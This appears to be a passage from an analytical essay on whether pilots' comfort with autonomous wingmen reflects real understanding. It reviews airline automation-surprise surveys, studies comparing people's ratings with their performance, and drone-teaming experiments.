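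Neither analysis measured prediction. Peng and colleagues mention the hope that familiar driving will help people anticipate a car's manoeuvres, but nobody asked the drivers what the car would do next. A driver could find a style natural because they had correctly predicted how the car would take each bend, or because nothing in the ride had bothered them.

### How far ahead motion can help

The gains in the handover experiments were about a tenth of a second, which could matter in close formation. At a closing speed of 200 knots, two aircraft come about 11 metres closer in 0.11 seconds. A pilot who can tell early which way a wingman is turning has more time to avoid it. It is unknown whether pilots would gain as much as people at a table, since pilots see the wingman from farther away and have other things to watch.

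Natural motion can't reveal a rule that nothing has yet triggered, such as a wingman's response to a lost datalink, so the pilot has to learn the rule some other way. Knowing a machine's pattern can also make it unnecessary to read its motion. In the tea experiment, one person noticed that the robot picked up the cups in a repeating order, and he identified the right cup almost at once, even though the robot was using the hard-to-read functional motion.

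Once something has triggered a rule, legible motion could shorten the surprise. If a wingman turned clearly towards home after losing its link, the pilot would have a chance to notice sooner than if it drifted away gradually. The pilot would still have to be looking at it and think of a lost link as a possible explanation.

A designer can also use signals other than motion. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot explicitly give way or ask for clarification when its motion can't resolve an ambiguity. For a wingman, the equivalent might be a cockpit message giving the current task and the reason for a turn. A message could also explain what the wingman will do if the link fails, but it would have to reach the pilot before the failure.

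### Does humanlike motion make people expect human judgement?

Kruse and colleagues warn that a humanlike robot may mislead people about its abilities. Similarly, pilots might expect human judgement from an autonomous wingman that flies like a human. For example, a human wingman who lost radio contact could still watch the leader and respond to hand signals, and a pilot might assume that the autonomous wingman would do the same.

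*From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* suggests that people in an automated car may use its driving style to form expectations about how it will respond in different traffic situations. Someone who has seen a car brake gently at every junction might conclude that it is cautious in general. That conclusion could be wrong, because different software may handle an emergency. However, the paper only suggests how people reason and does not show that their expectations are wrong.

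The 2013 handover experiments hint that people are less careful with humanlike machines. People reached for the cube about a quarter of a second sooner when the robot was a humanoid than when it was an industrial arm with no head or torso. Huber and colleagues reproduced this difference in their model by assuming that people wanted more certainty before acting with the industrial arm. But reaching sooner was not a mistake, since the cube arrived where people expected it. The robots also differed in appearance and joint arrangement, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond to humanlike motion in an aircraft that doesn't look human.

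The tea experiment gives some evidence against the worry. The erratic functional motion led people to talk as if the robot had a mind, though it was only following an inefficient path. One person thought that it had "its own agenda", another that it had tricked them, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three. People can read intentions into motion that is nothing like a human's, so making a wingman fly less naturally would not reliably stop pilots from expecting judgement that it does not have.

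## Do people who are comfortable with a machine also predict it well?

If comfort came from having correct expectations, people who feel comfortable with a machine should be surprised by it less often than others and do better on tests of what they know about it. Airline pilots are a good group to check because researchers have been asking them since the 1980s about their attitudes to automation and the times it has surprised them. Other studies have measured both how people feel about a machine and how well they perform with it.

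### Pilots who liked the automation and still met surprises

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines over three years. (A glass cockpit replaces many of the traditional dials with computer screens.) The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

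Wiener also asked the pilots to agree or disagree with a list of statements, including that the 757's automation still did things that surprised them and that it still had modes and features they did not understand. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed with the first statement and about 20 per cent with the second. Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to the 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots in their own survey.

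Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation later used similar statements on a much larger scale. For its *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), it sent 5,023 questionnaires to pilots at airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and got 1,268 back. Most of these pilots flew Boeings, and most of the rest flew Airbuses.

| Survey | Pilots | Automation still surprises them | They don't understand some modes |
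|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Boeing 757, more than a year on the aircraft | About 55% | About 20% |
| Sarter and Woods | Boeing 737-300 | About 67% | About 45% |
| Bureau of Air Safety Investigation | Several Boeing and Airbus types | 61% | 15% |

Sarter and Woods thought their results basically replicated Wiener's. That is fair for surprises, but more than twice as many of their pilots admitted to not understanding some modes. Inexperience may explain part of the difference. About 54 per cent of the pilots who were new to highly automated aircraft did not understand some modes, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown one before. The 11 per cent represents only two of 19 pilots, though.

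Experience also reduced surprises, but by less. In the same survey, 42 per cent of the pilots who had flown another highly automated aircraft still encountered surprises, although almost none of them said there were modes they did not understand.

The Australian figures show a similar gap. Even if every pilot who agreed that there were modes they did not understand also reported surprises, at least 46 per cent of the pilots reported surprises but did not agree. Some of them had probably just missed a mode change, while others may have had a gap in their knowledge without realising it.

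Surprises did not turn most pilots against automation either. Only 10 per cent of the pilots in the Australian survey thought automation had gone too far. By the same arithmetic, at least half had met surprises and did not think this. Many also knew that they made mistakes with it, as 73 per cent reported having accidentally selected a wrong mode at some point.

The Australian investigators asked pilots to describe an event in which they had trouble with modes, and 338 did. About 16 per cent of these events happened during a go-around, or abandoned landing, which is a large share for something airline pilots seldom do. One pilot complained that crews never practised an ordinary go-around with both engines working, even in the simulator.

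Comparisons between groups of pilots in the Australian survey conflict on how attitude relates to surprise. First officers reported more surprises than captains (65 per cent against 55 per cent on Boeings), but fewer of them thought that automation had gone too far (7 per cent against 11 per cent). Airbus captains, however, reported both more surprises than Boeing captains and more worry that the automation might be doing something they didn't know about (33 per cent against 16 per cent). The second comparison is more relevant because worry is closer to the opposite of comfort than a general opinion about automation is, and it suggests that comfort and surprise are linked.

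### Ninety-one comfortable pilots out of 94

Wiener later asked pilots directly about comfort in a study with Rebecca Chute and John Moses, *Transition to Glass* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1999). They followed Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the Boeing 757, which was the first glass cockpit for most of them. The pilots filled in questionnaires on the first day of training, a few months after training, and after about a year of flying the aircraft.

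The last questionnaire asked, "Do you feel 'comfortable' in the 757 now?" Of the 94 pilots who gave a valid answer, 91 said yes. The researchers took "comfortable" to mean that a pilot felt relaxed and also felt confident of managing the automation and responding properly to abnormal situations. But a year of mostly normal flights gives a pilot little chance to find out whether that confidence is justified.

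The researchers also asked the pilots for examples of errors with the automation that they had made or seen others make. Across the second and third questionnaires, they counted 52 programming errors, 23 cases of over-reliance, surprise or lost awareness, and 14 of confusion about modes. In the second questionnaire, one pilot wrote that the 757's vertical navigation "rarely operates as I think it should", probably because the pilot did not fully understand what the system used to make its decisions.

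Between the second and third questionnaires, pilots became less likely to agree that the 757 had modes and features they did not understand. Comfort and understanding may therefore have grown together as the pilots gained experience, but the pilots were again rating their own understanding.

Only three pilots answered no, so the comfort question could hardly separate those who understood the aircraft from those who didn't. If 20 per cent of the 94 pilots did not understand some modes, as in Wiener's earlier study, that would be about 19 pilots, and at least 16 of them must have said they were comfortable. A wingman programme could easily run into the same problem. If nearly every pilot gives a high comfort rating after a few months, the rating no longer helps identify who needs more training.

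The 94 pilots may also have been unusually happy with the aircraft. The study began with 150 volunteers, and many of those who transferred off the 757 dropped out. Some pilots had transferred because of its flight schedules, but others may have done so because they never got used to the aircraft.

### What percentages for a whole group can hide

A survey can show that most pilots are comfortable and that many have gaps in their knowledge without showing whether the comfortable pilots are the ones with the gaps. For example, two squadrons of 100 pilots could each have 90 who are comfortable with their wingmen and 60 who can predict what the wingmen will do.

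| Squadron | Comfortable pilots who predict well | Uncomfortable pilots who predict well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 90 (67%) | 0 of 10 |
| B | 50 of 90 (56%) | 10 of 10 |

In squadron A, every uncomfortable pilot predicts badly, so comfort is a sign of understanding. In squadron B, the uncomfortable pilots are the ones who know what might go wrong. The squadrons have identical totals, so they can be told apart only by comparing each pilot's comfort with that pilot's predictions.

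Hutchins, Holder and Hayward made part of that comparison in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. In 1998, they surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline with 15 of Wiener's statements and a new one about checking the mode display. They received 562 usable replies and worked out which answers tended to come from the same pilots.

Their results are the best survey evidence that comfort and surprise are linked. They used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of answers on which people differ most. The main combination accounted for 28 per cent of the variation and ran from comfort with automation to discomfort. Pilots at the uncomfortable end tended to report surprises, modes they did not understand and feeling like a "button pusher". Those at the comfortable end tended to say that they always knew which mode was active and that automation helped them do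 their job.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable and reported fewer surprises. Total flying hours made no measurable difference to comfort, which suggests that pilots become comfortable by using automation in particular. We would expect this if comfort came partly from learning how the system behaves.

The second combination, which accounted for 11 per cent of the variation, is more worrying. Pilots who scored high on it reported surprises and modes they did not understand, and they tended not to say they always knew which mode was active. Yet they also tended to say automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft. Hutchins and colleagues called this pattern "magic", a word some pilots used for automation in interviews. These pilots seemed to think it worked well without knowing why.

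A group of 105 pilots who scored very high on seeing automation as magic were less comfortable with it than the largest group, of 305 pilots, and had less experience. Hutchins and colleagues suggested that pilots may begin with the magical view and replace it as they learn how the system works. If so, a new pilot's belief that a wingman is helpful would be weak evidence that the pilot understands it, though an experienced pilot's comfort might be somewhat better evidence.

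The analysis relies entirely on pilots' self-reports. A pilot who wants to seem competent, or who is generally cheerful, may answer every question favourably, and that alone would create a correlation between comfort and reported understanding. Hutchins and colleagues suspected that some pilots, when asked whether they always checked the mode display, would describe the correct procedure rather than their own practice. Several pilots admitted that they didn't always check it, then wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

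Pilots can also report only the surprises they noticed. A pilot who catches every harmless mode change could therefore report more surprises and less comfort than one who rarely checks the display, even though the first pilot has better mode awareness.

### Overconfidence about one's own knowledge

Sarter and Woods pointed out that people often misjudge how much they know and can overestimate it, especially when a device gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Pilots who work around the parts of a system they don't understand have less and less reason to learn about them. Training can add to the problem. One pilot in the Continental study thought that the computer-based lessons "lulled one into a false sense of confidence".

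Mauro and colleagues asked airline pilots to explain automation surprises and to rate their own knowledge of automation. Only eight pilots, or 4.6 per cent, said they knew a small or very small amount, and the average rating was somewhat better than moderate. But 54 of the 89 pilots who received the hardest question, about the descent that missed its height restrictions, could not explain it.

At most eight of those 54 had said they knew little. Even allowing for a few pilots who left that question blank, more than 40 who rated their knowledge as at least moderate could not explain the descent. Their ratings may still have been right overall, since a pilot can know a fair amount about automation and fail one hard question. But a general rating is a poor guide to whether a pilot understands a particular behaviour, and a wingman's pilot may need to understand one behaviour very well.

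People overestimate their understanding of much simpler machines too. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then asked them to explain step by step how each device worked and to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had shown people what they didn't know. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

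An ordinary comfort questionnaire does not show pilots what they don't know about the wingman. The same pilot could rate their understanding of it quite differently before and after being asked a question such as "what will it do if it loses its link?"

Mica Endsley's meta-analysis *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020) combined studies that had measured situation awareness with both objective tests and self-ratings, and found that the two agreed only weakly. *Situation awareness* means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next, so mode awareness is roughly situation awareness of the automation. In an objective test, researchers may pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask questions whose answers they can check. For self-ratings, they ask people how aware they were.

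Endsley developed one of the best-known methods of pausing a simulation, and so has a stake in the debate, but the meta-analysis draws on other researchers' data as well. A better reason for caution is that both kinds of measurement contain random error, which makes any correlation between them look smaller than it is. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{rating}}\,R_{\text{test}}}$$

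where the two *R*s are the reliabilities of the rating and the test, and a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose that people's real awareness and their sense of it correlate at 0.6, the rating has a reliability of 0.8, and a short test has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would then be only 0.38. Some of the weak agreement that Endsley found could therefore come from short, noisy tests. But a programme that wanted to use comfort ratings in place of tests would have to use the ratings as they are, random error included.

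### Liking a partner and scoring well with it

Studies of people working with AI also find that ratings can differ from results. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with two artificial partners. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order using a limited number of hints. Much of the skill is working out why a partner gave a particular hint.

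One partner followed rules that a person had written. The other had learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The teams' scores did not differ significantly between the two partners, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one on nearly all the ratings and generally viewed the other negatively.

AI systems have improved enormously since 2021, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people would now play with a learned partner. It still shows that people can strongly prefer one partner without measurably doing better with it. It doesn't show that the preference was mistaken, because the rule-based partner may have been easier to predict, and the ratings may have reflected that difference even though the score did not. Siu and colleagues could have tested this by having the players forecast their partner's moves and checking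 the forecasts, but they did not.

Buçinca and colleagues compared ratings, predictions and performance in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). People made decisions about the fat content of meals with help from an AI that explained its advice. Their ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed with its help.

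In a separate task, people used the explanations to predict the AI's decisions. Their results did not predict how well they would make real decisions with the AI either, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing comfort ratings with prediction probes. A pilot might correctly predict a wingman's next turn in a classroom but fail to use that knowledge in flight, much as some of the pilots in training knew facts about the autothrottle that they could not apply. Probes are more convincing when they are given during the task and concern behaviour that affects the pilot's next decision.

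People can even be wrong about whether a machine has helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers doing 246 tasks on software they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer.

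The slowdown no longer applies, because programming tools are now far better than those of early 2025, but the misjudgement is more likely to last. The experts were doing familiar work and had just spent hours with the tools, yet they thought the tools had sped them up. They also had no easy way to notice the error, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

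### Military aircrew checking a drone's targets

The closest of these experiments to the wingman case comes from the French Air and Space Force Academy. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) had 40 military aircrew fly a fighter in virtual reality. Each flight lasted 15 minutes and followed the terrain at low altitude. Every 90 seconds, a simulated autonomous drone proposed a target for the aircrew member to check.

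Each proposal contained an image with a target and a reference point, and a sentence about where one was relative to the other. While flying, the aircrew member had up to ten seconds to decide whether the sentence was correct. Half of the sentences were correct, so someone who guessed every time would be wrong about half the time.

All 40 people flew the mission twice, 24 hours apart. After the first flight, 18 of them practised the target task on a computer for about 45 minutes, with feedback after each answer. The other 22 did no training. After each flight, everybody rated their workload by answering questions about mental demand, time pressure, effort and how well they thought they had done.

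| Group | Errors, first flight | Errors, second flight | Workload rating, first flight | Workload rating, second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 14.4 | 13.2 |

Both groups did about as well as guessing on the first flight. Training then cut errors by nearly half, while the untrained group's smaller improvement could have been due to chance. The trained group also became faster, taking 6.0 seconds per answer on the second flight compared with 7.1 for the untrained group.

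The workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups. Hurault and colleagues think people had probably just got used to the simulator and the task. A programme that looked only at the ratings might have concluded that both groups were learning to work with the drone, although the untrained aircrew were still wrong on 43 per cent of the drone's proposals.

Comfort could rise in the same way. A second flight with a wingman will often feel easier than the first because the cockpit, the controls and the sight of a drone nearby are familiar, even if the pilot has learned nothing about the drone's rules. A programme can check for this by including a group that gets the extra flying time but no extra training, as the researchers did here.

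The experiment is limited as evidence about comfort because the aircrew rated their workload, which is a different feeling. Those ratings also covered the whole flight, including the flying, while the training improved only one part of it. The aircrew judged whether a statement was true, which tests task performance, but they did not have to predict what the drone would do next. Someone could become excellent at checking the drone's targets without knowing when it would turn for home.

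### When good ratings do go with good performance

Ratings still have some value despite these cases. In *Measuring Usability: Preference vs. Performance* (1994), Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy reviewed studies in which people used different computer systems. They found that people usually performed better with the system they preferred, though there were exceptions.

That finding fits many ordinary uses of a computer, because users can feel the effects of a bad design. Having to search through five menus to print a page, for example, both slows people down and makes them like the system less. The programmers in the 2025 experiment lacked that feedback because they could not see how long each task would have taken without AI.

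The link should also be stronger when the same people try two designs on the same task, since they then have something to compare. A wingman programme could reasonably use ratings to compare versions of its software. If pilots fly the same simulated patrol with two versions and strongly prefer one, the designers have good reason to look for what is wrong with the other. But a commander can't use that preference to judge whether a particular pilot is ready to fly with the preferred version.

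Some ratings are better evidence of understanding than others. Mauro and colleagues found a link between rating a flight management system as predictable and explaining it well. The link also held for two individual events, a takeoff on which the aircraft failed to turn when ordered and the difficult descent, but they found no link for the other three. So a pilot's sense that a system is predictable can be a sign of understanding, but the mixed results are a reason not to rely on it too much.

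For the descent, pilots who rated the system as more complex also explained it better. This is compatible with the result for predictability, because a system can have many parts and still follow rules that an expert knows. Pilots who thought the system was simple may not have known how much it was calculating. A wingman that seems simple could get high comfort ratings from pilots who have not yet discovered how complicated its rules are.

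Even a rating that tracked performance perfectly might not measure how well pilots predict the machine. Pilots can perform well with a machine they don't understand, like the pilot who disconnected the autothrottle only because they thought it was standard procedure. A pilot can also perform poorly despite knowing exactly what the wingman is about to do, for example if they are too busy to act on it.

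## How far do the cockpit findings carry over to an autonomous wingman?

Nobody seems to have repeated Sarter and Woods's experiment with fighter pilots and autonomous wingmen, so the case for expecting similar results rests partly on analogy. On airliners, most surprises come from automation that acts without immediate direction, gaps in the pilot's mental model and weak feedback. If a wingman has more of all three, it should surprise its pilot more often. The evidence from airliners is good, but whether wingmen will have more of all three depends on their design and use, and most are still prototypes.

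### Acting without an immediate order

Unprompted action is clearly a stronger factor for a wingman than for an airliner's autopilot. The autopilot does a few things unprompted, such as levelling off at a chosen height, but a wingman is supposed to act unprompted nearly all the time, since the pilot orders a patrol and the software chooses every turn.

Autonomy software can surprise a pilot even on a simple task. Greg Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a YFQ-42A. The software had to hold a height and speed and choose which way to turn to stay inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

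Other surprises are not errors. Suppose one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route without much thought, but the software might stop following the boundary and cut the corner to cover more ground. Search calls such behaviour "both correct and unexpected" and recommends that Air Force manuals teach operators to judge surprises on their merits. That is sensible, but a pilot can't judge a surprising action without knowing why the wingman took it. The pilot needs to distinguish useful surprises from faults, because overruling every unexpected turn would lose much of the software's benefit and accepting every one would let the faults through.

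Experienced pilots seem to lose track of automation more easily when it acts without their approval. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. When the workload left a set range, the automation either took over a job or handed one back automatically, or it suggested the change and let the pilot decide. The pilots understood the situation much better when they made the decision. This result may not fully carry over to a wingman, because the automation in the study took over jobs that the pilots had been doing themselves, while a wingman does a job that its pilot never had.

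### An autopilot that steered around danger

In a 2024 experiment, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested people with a more independent aircraft (*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*). Participants in a simulated cabin searched a coastline for enemy ships while an automated pilot flew. The aircraft took damage if it came within range of a ship's weapons. In "waypoint" mode, the autopilot followed a search pattern and the participant had to steer the aircraft around the ships. In "collision avoidance" mode, the autopilot avoided the ships by itself.

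To do this, the software calculated a safety margin for each enemy ship:

$$h_j = \lVert x - z_j\rVert^2 - D_j^2$$

Here *x* is the aircraft's position, *z* is the ship's position and *D* is the range of its weapons, so the margin is positive as long as the aircraft is out of range. The software then looked for the steering command closest to the planned one that kept every margin from shrinking too fast:

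$$\dot h_j \ge -\alpha(h_j)\quad\text{for every ship } j$$

The function α sets how fast a margin may shrink. Suppose a stationary ship has a range of 10 kilometres and the margin may shrink by at most its own value per minute. The aircraft may then approach at up to 1.8 kilometres per minute when it is 12 kilometres away, at up to 0.5 kilometres per minute when it is 10.5 kilometres away, and not at all when it is 10 kilometres away.

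Sometimes there were so many ships that no command satisfied all the conditions. The software then failed without warning, and the aircraft flew on into weapons range unless the person steered it away. Someone who had watched it avoid every ship so far had little reason to expect it to fail.

In *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues report that the collision-avoidance mode was participants' "clear favorite" of four modes and reduced damage to the aircraft. But on the busier flights, only 44 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after using it, compared with 70 per cent after using waypoint mode. On the quieter flights, awareness did not differ between the two modes.

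Participants seem to have preferred a machine that left them less aware, but the measure of awareness was weak. They answered only one question per flight, and the questions differed. One was how many enemy ships there were, and another, which may have been harder, was which quarter of the area was emptiest. None of the published examples was about what the autopilot would do next.

Preference also differed from comfort. In a final questionnaire about the autopilot as a whole, most participants said it was not comfortable to work with. Those who had experienced a failure said they trusted it less afterwards, unlike most of the Dutch airline pilots, whose trust did not change after a surprise. The damage to the aircraft may have made these failures harder to overlook.

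In a companion paper, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues cover all four modes and 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flight experience. They found that awareness on the busier flights was highest in a mode where the autopilot suggested a new search pattern and the person accepted or rejected it. As in the Army experiment, people seemed to be more aware when they had to make a decision. A fighter pilot could approve a wingman's change of task in this way, but could not approve every turn in a dogfight.

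### Gaps in the pilot's mental model

The 737-300 pilots had gaps in their mental models even though their system had a fixed list of modes they could study. A wingman that has learned its behaviour may have no such list. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts many numbers that together turn sensor readings into actions. These numbers may contain no readable rule such as "if an enemy approaches from behind, turn left", so a manual can describe what the wingman tends to do but not list everything it might do.

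Pilots may fill gaps in their understanding of the wingman with what they know about people. Search points out that software trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape. A human pilot would usually find the change of mission harder. A fighter pilot who judged the wingman by human standards would then be more relaxed about the change of area, even though the wingman would be less reliable there.

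Software updates add to the problem, much as slightly different versions of the flight software did for the 737-300 pilots. If an air force updates its wingmen every few weeks, pilots will have more differences to learn. The air force could limit this by keeping the most important rules the same in every version.

Some wingmen don't need learned behaviour, and engineers can put fixed rules around a learned system, but people can also mispredict a machine with simple rules. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people, nearly all regular video-game players, to search for targets on a map. Each person flew one simulated aircraft, and rule-based software flew another.

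A third of the participants first read a six-page document about the software, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to describe AI models. Another third practised with the software for one round, and the rest got only basic instructions. After four four-minute rounds, everyone answered three questions about what the software would do in a given situation. These were prediction probes, but participants answered them after the mission instead of during it.

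| What would the software do? | Basic instructions | Read the document | Practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a distant cluster of targets or a single nearby one | 45% correct | 60% | 47% |
| Make a detour for targets on the way to an area the person had chosen | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| Give priority to an area with six more targets than the others | 30% | 45% | 47% |

The last question was about an area with six more targets than the next one, but the software gave priority to an area only if it had at least seven more. More than half of the people who had read about the software's decision rules still got the question wrong.

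People with basic instructions answered an average of 1.50 of the three questions correctly, and the other two groups averaged about 1.85. The difference could easily be due to chance. If every question had two possible answers, like the example Bowers and colleagues printed, guessing would also give an average of 1.5.

The three groups scored almost the same in the game (1,275, 1,287 and 1,295 points), so a good score did not require accurate predictions. That may be partly because some predictions didn't matter much. Someone who thinks six extra targets are enough will be wrong only occasionally, and can order the software to search elsewhere. A wrong belief about when a wingman goes home could do more harm.

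Eight of the people who had read the document said they still needed one or two rounds to put the information into practice, much like the airline trainees with inert knowledge. Prior knowledge of AI did not reliably help. Among those who had read the document or practised, people with AI experience averaged 1.45 correct answers and the others 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suggested that the experienced people had brought wrong assumptions about how such software behaves. Fighter pilots might bring assumptions from human wingmen, but this experiment did not test that.

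### Feedback from an aircraft the pilot is not in

An airline pilot gets feedback from the instruments and from the aircraft's movement. A Canadian test programme shows how strongly pilots can react to that movement. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of the programme's tests with a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. A test pilot could supervise it from on board or from the ground.

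In level flight, the software always gave a smoother ride and followed the route more precisely than the test pilot did, and the crew gradually came to trust it more. But just after take-off, any sudden nose-down movement, even a safe one, made pilots distrust it. A photograph from one of the riskier phases shows the pilot's hand hovering over the switch that disengages the software.

Smooth motion can differ from humanlike motion, and it does not always please a pilot. On the ground, the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human would, and the test pilot sometimes took over out of impatience.

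Wang and colleagues asked two pilots and three engineers to watch recordings of their own tests and estimate how much they had trusted the aircraft, from 0 to 1. The participants may have misremembered, and the study did not test whether they could predict what the aircraft would do.

The pilot of a crewed fighter can't feel a wingman drop its nose. In close formation, the pilot can see the movement, perhaps more easily than an airline pilot can picture a path stored in a computer. When the wingman is farther away, the pilot depends on a datalink. European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) describes a test in which an F-35 teamed up with an MQ-20 drone over a satellite link. When the wingman is out of sight, its natural motion can't help the pilot predict what it will do unless the display shows that motion.

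The link also adds delay. Suppose a report of a wrong turn takes one second to arrive, the pilot takes three seconds to respond, and the order takes another second to reach the wingman. At 400 knots, the wingman will have flown about a kilometre in the wrong direction. That could be dangerous if another aircraft is nearby but may not matter on a distant patrol.

A lost link is worse, because the same event changes the wingman's behaviour and cuts off the pilot's information about it. Feedback may be better than an airliner's when the wingman is close, but if the link fails while the wingman is out of sight, the pilot has to rely entirely on a mental model. A good display can help until the link fails, and afterwards it can still show what the wingman should be doing.

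### Several wingmen at once

The number of drones one person can control depends on the task. Someone landing a drone with a joystick can control only that one, while someone overseeing drones that patrol fixed areas could potentially control hundreds. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time for only one command every five minutes. With four wingmen, each would get a command every 20 minutes on average and would have to act by itself in between.

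More wingmen also mean more chances for a surprise. The Dutch airline pilots reported roughly one surprise every 112 flights. If each of four wingmen surprised the pilot that often, independently of the others, the pilot would be surprised about once every 28 flights. The real rate could be very different, and the surprises would not always be independent. If all four run the same software and jamming cuts all their links, a pilot who misunderstands how they respond to a lost link will be wrong about all four at once.

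Fighter pilots can at least tell a good wingman from a bad one. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a simulator experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four wingmen for errors and chose one to attack a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one wingman was unreliable. This increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three.

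That was the right response in this experiment, because the other three were reliable. It could be a mistake if the wingmen shared a software fault that had so far shown up in only one of them. The experiment measured trust and workload. The pilots had to spot errors, which is easier than predicting them.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) also found that trust followed reliability. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four wingmen from an F-16 simulator. The wingmen's sensors helped to distinguish the radar signals of real targets from those of decoys. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 in missions where the advice was good or started out good, and 2.4 where it was bad or started out bad.

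Trust did not change much when the quality of the advice changed during a mission. Scielzo and Lin concluded that early experience had anchored that trust. But the mission that started well also had three correct recommendations out of five, so people may have been judging the overall record. Participants learned after each decision whether it had been right, which a pilot in combat often would not.

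The pilots made more favourable comments about the wingmen than the novices did, and Scielzo and Lin took this to mean that the wingmen had behaved as the pilots expected. They may be right, but a pilot can like a wingman without having predicted what it would do. One of the questionnaires included an item on predictability, but this was also a rating rather than a test of prediction.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people worked with several drone teammates that had different levels of autonomy. The two highest levels led to less stress, lower workload and better performance overall. But in the "veto" condition, where the person's role was to stop decisions the drones had already made, people had trouble detecting the drones' mistakes. Trust scores did not reveal this problem, because they did not differ significantly between the levels.

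### Reasons to expect fewer surprises

A wingman can have much simpler controls than an airliner's flight computer. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* describes a test in which the F-22 pilot's commands covered waypoints, a combat air patrol and an attack on an airborne threat. Fifty-four of the reports in Sarter and Woods's survey concerned data entry, and a short menu of commands would prevent many errors of that kind. It would not prevent surprises about how the wingman carries out a command, and a short command leaves more for the software to decide.

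The wingman could also show or announce its intentions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies of displays that explain what automation is doing. Nine measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. In one, helicopter crews working with uncrewed aircraft had better awareness when symbols showed the reasons for the automation's actions, the expected results and the uncertainties.

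Air traffic controllers have used such displays to find faults in an AI system's reasoning. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI systems direct simulated traffic and commented on displays of the systems' reasoning. One display showed which other aircraft the system treated as relevant to a decision. A controller noticed that it was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another, though their speeds differed by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The controllers concluded that the system was too cautious. They were explaining its behaviour, which is part of understanding it, but the researchers did not report testing whether they could predict it.

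The Army experiment found the opposite effect. Vogl and colleagues compared a display that explained the automation's state and reasons with one that showed much less. With the fuller display, pilots had a higher workload and were worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen. The controllers could concentrate on the AI system, whereas the Army pilots had other jobs to do and the extra information competed for their attention. A fighter pilot's situation is closer to the Army pilots'. Vogl and colleagues recommended showing explanations only at certain times or on request. A short spoken message might also work, since the pilot would not have to look away from anything.

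Training is probably the best reason for optimism about autonomous wingmen. Airline pilots had to learn much of their automation on the job, where they had few chances to experience rare events. In a simulator, fighter pilots could practise losing the link to a wingman ten times in an afternoon. Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026) describes F-35 pilots flying with simulated wingmen to develop tactics. Pilots involved this early may also be able to get a wingman's surprising behaviour changed, which airline pilots could rarely do with an aircraft already in service.

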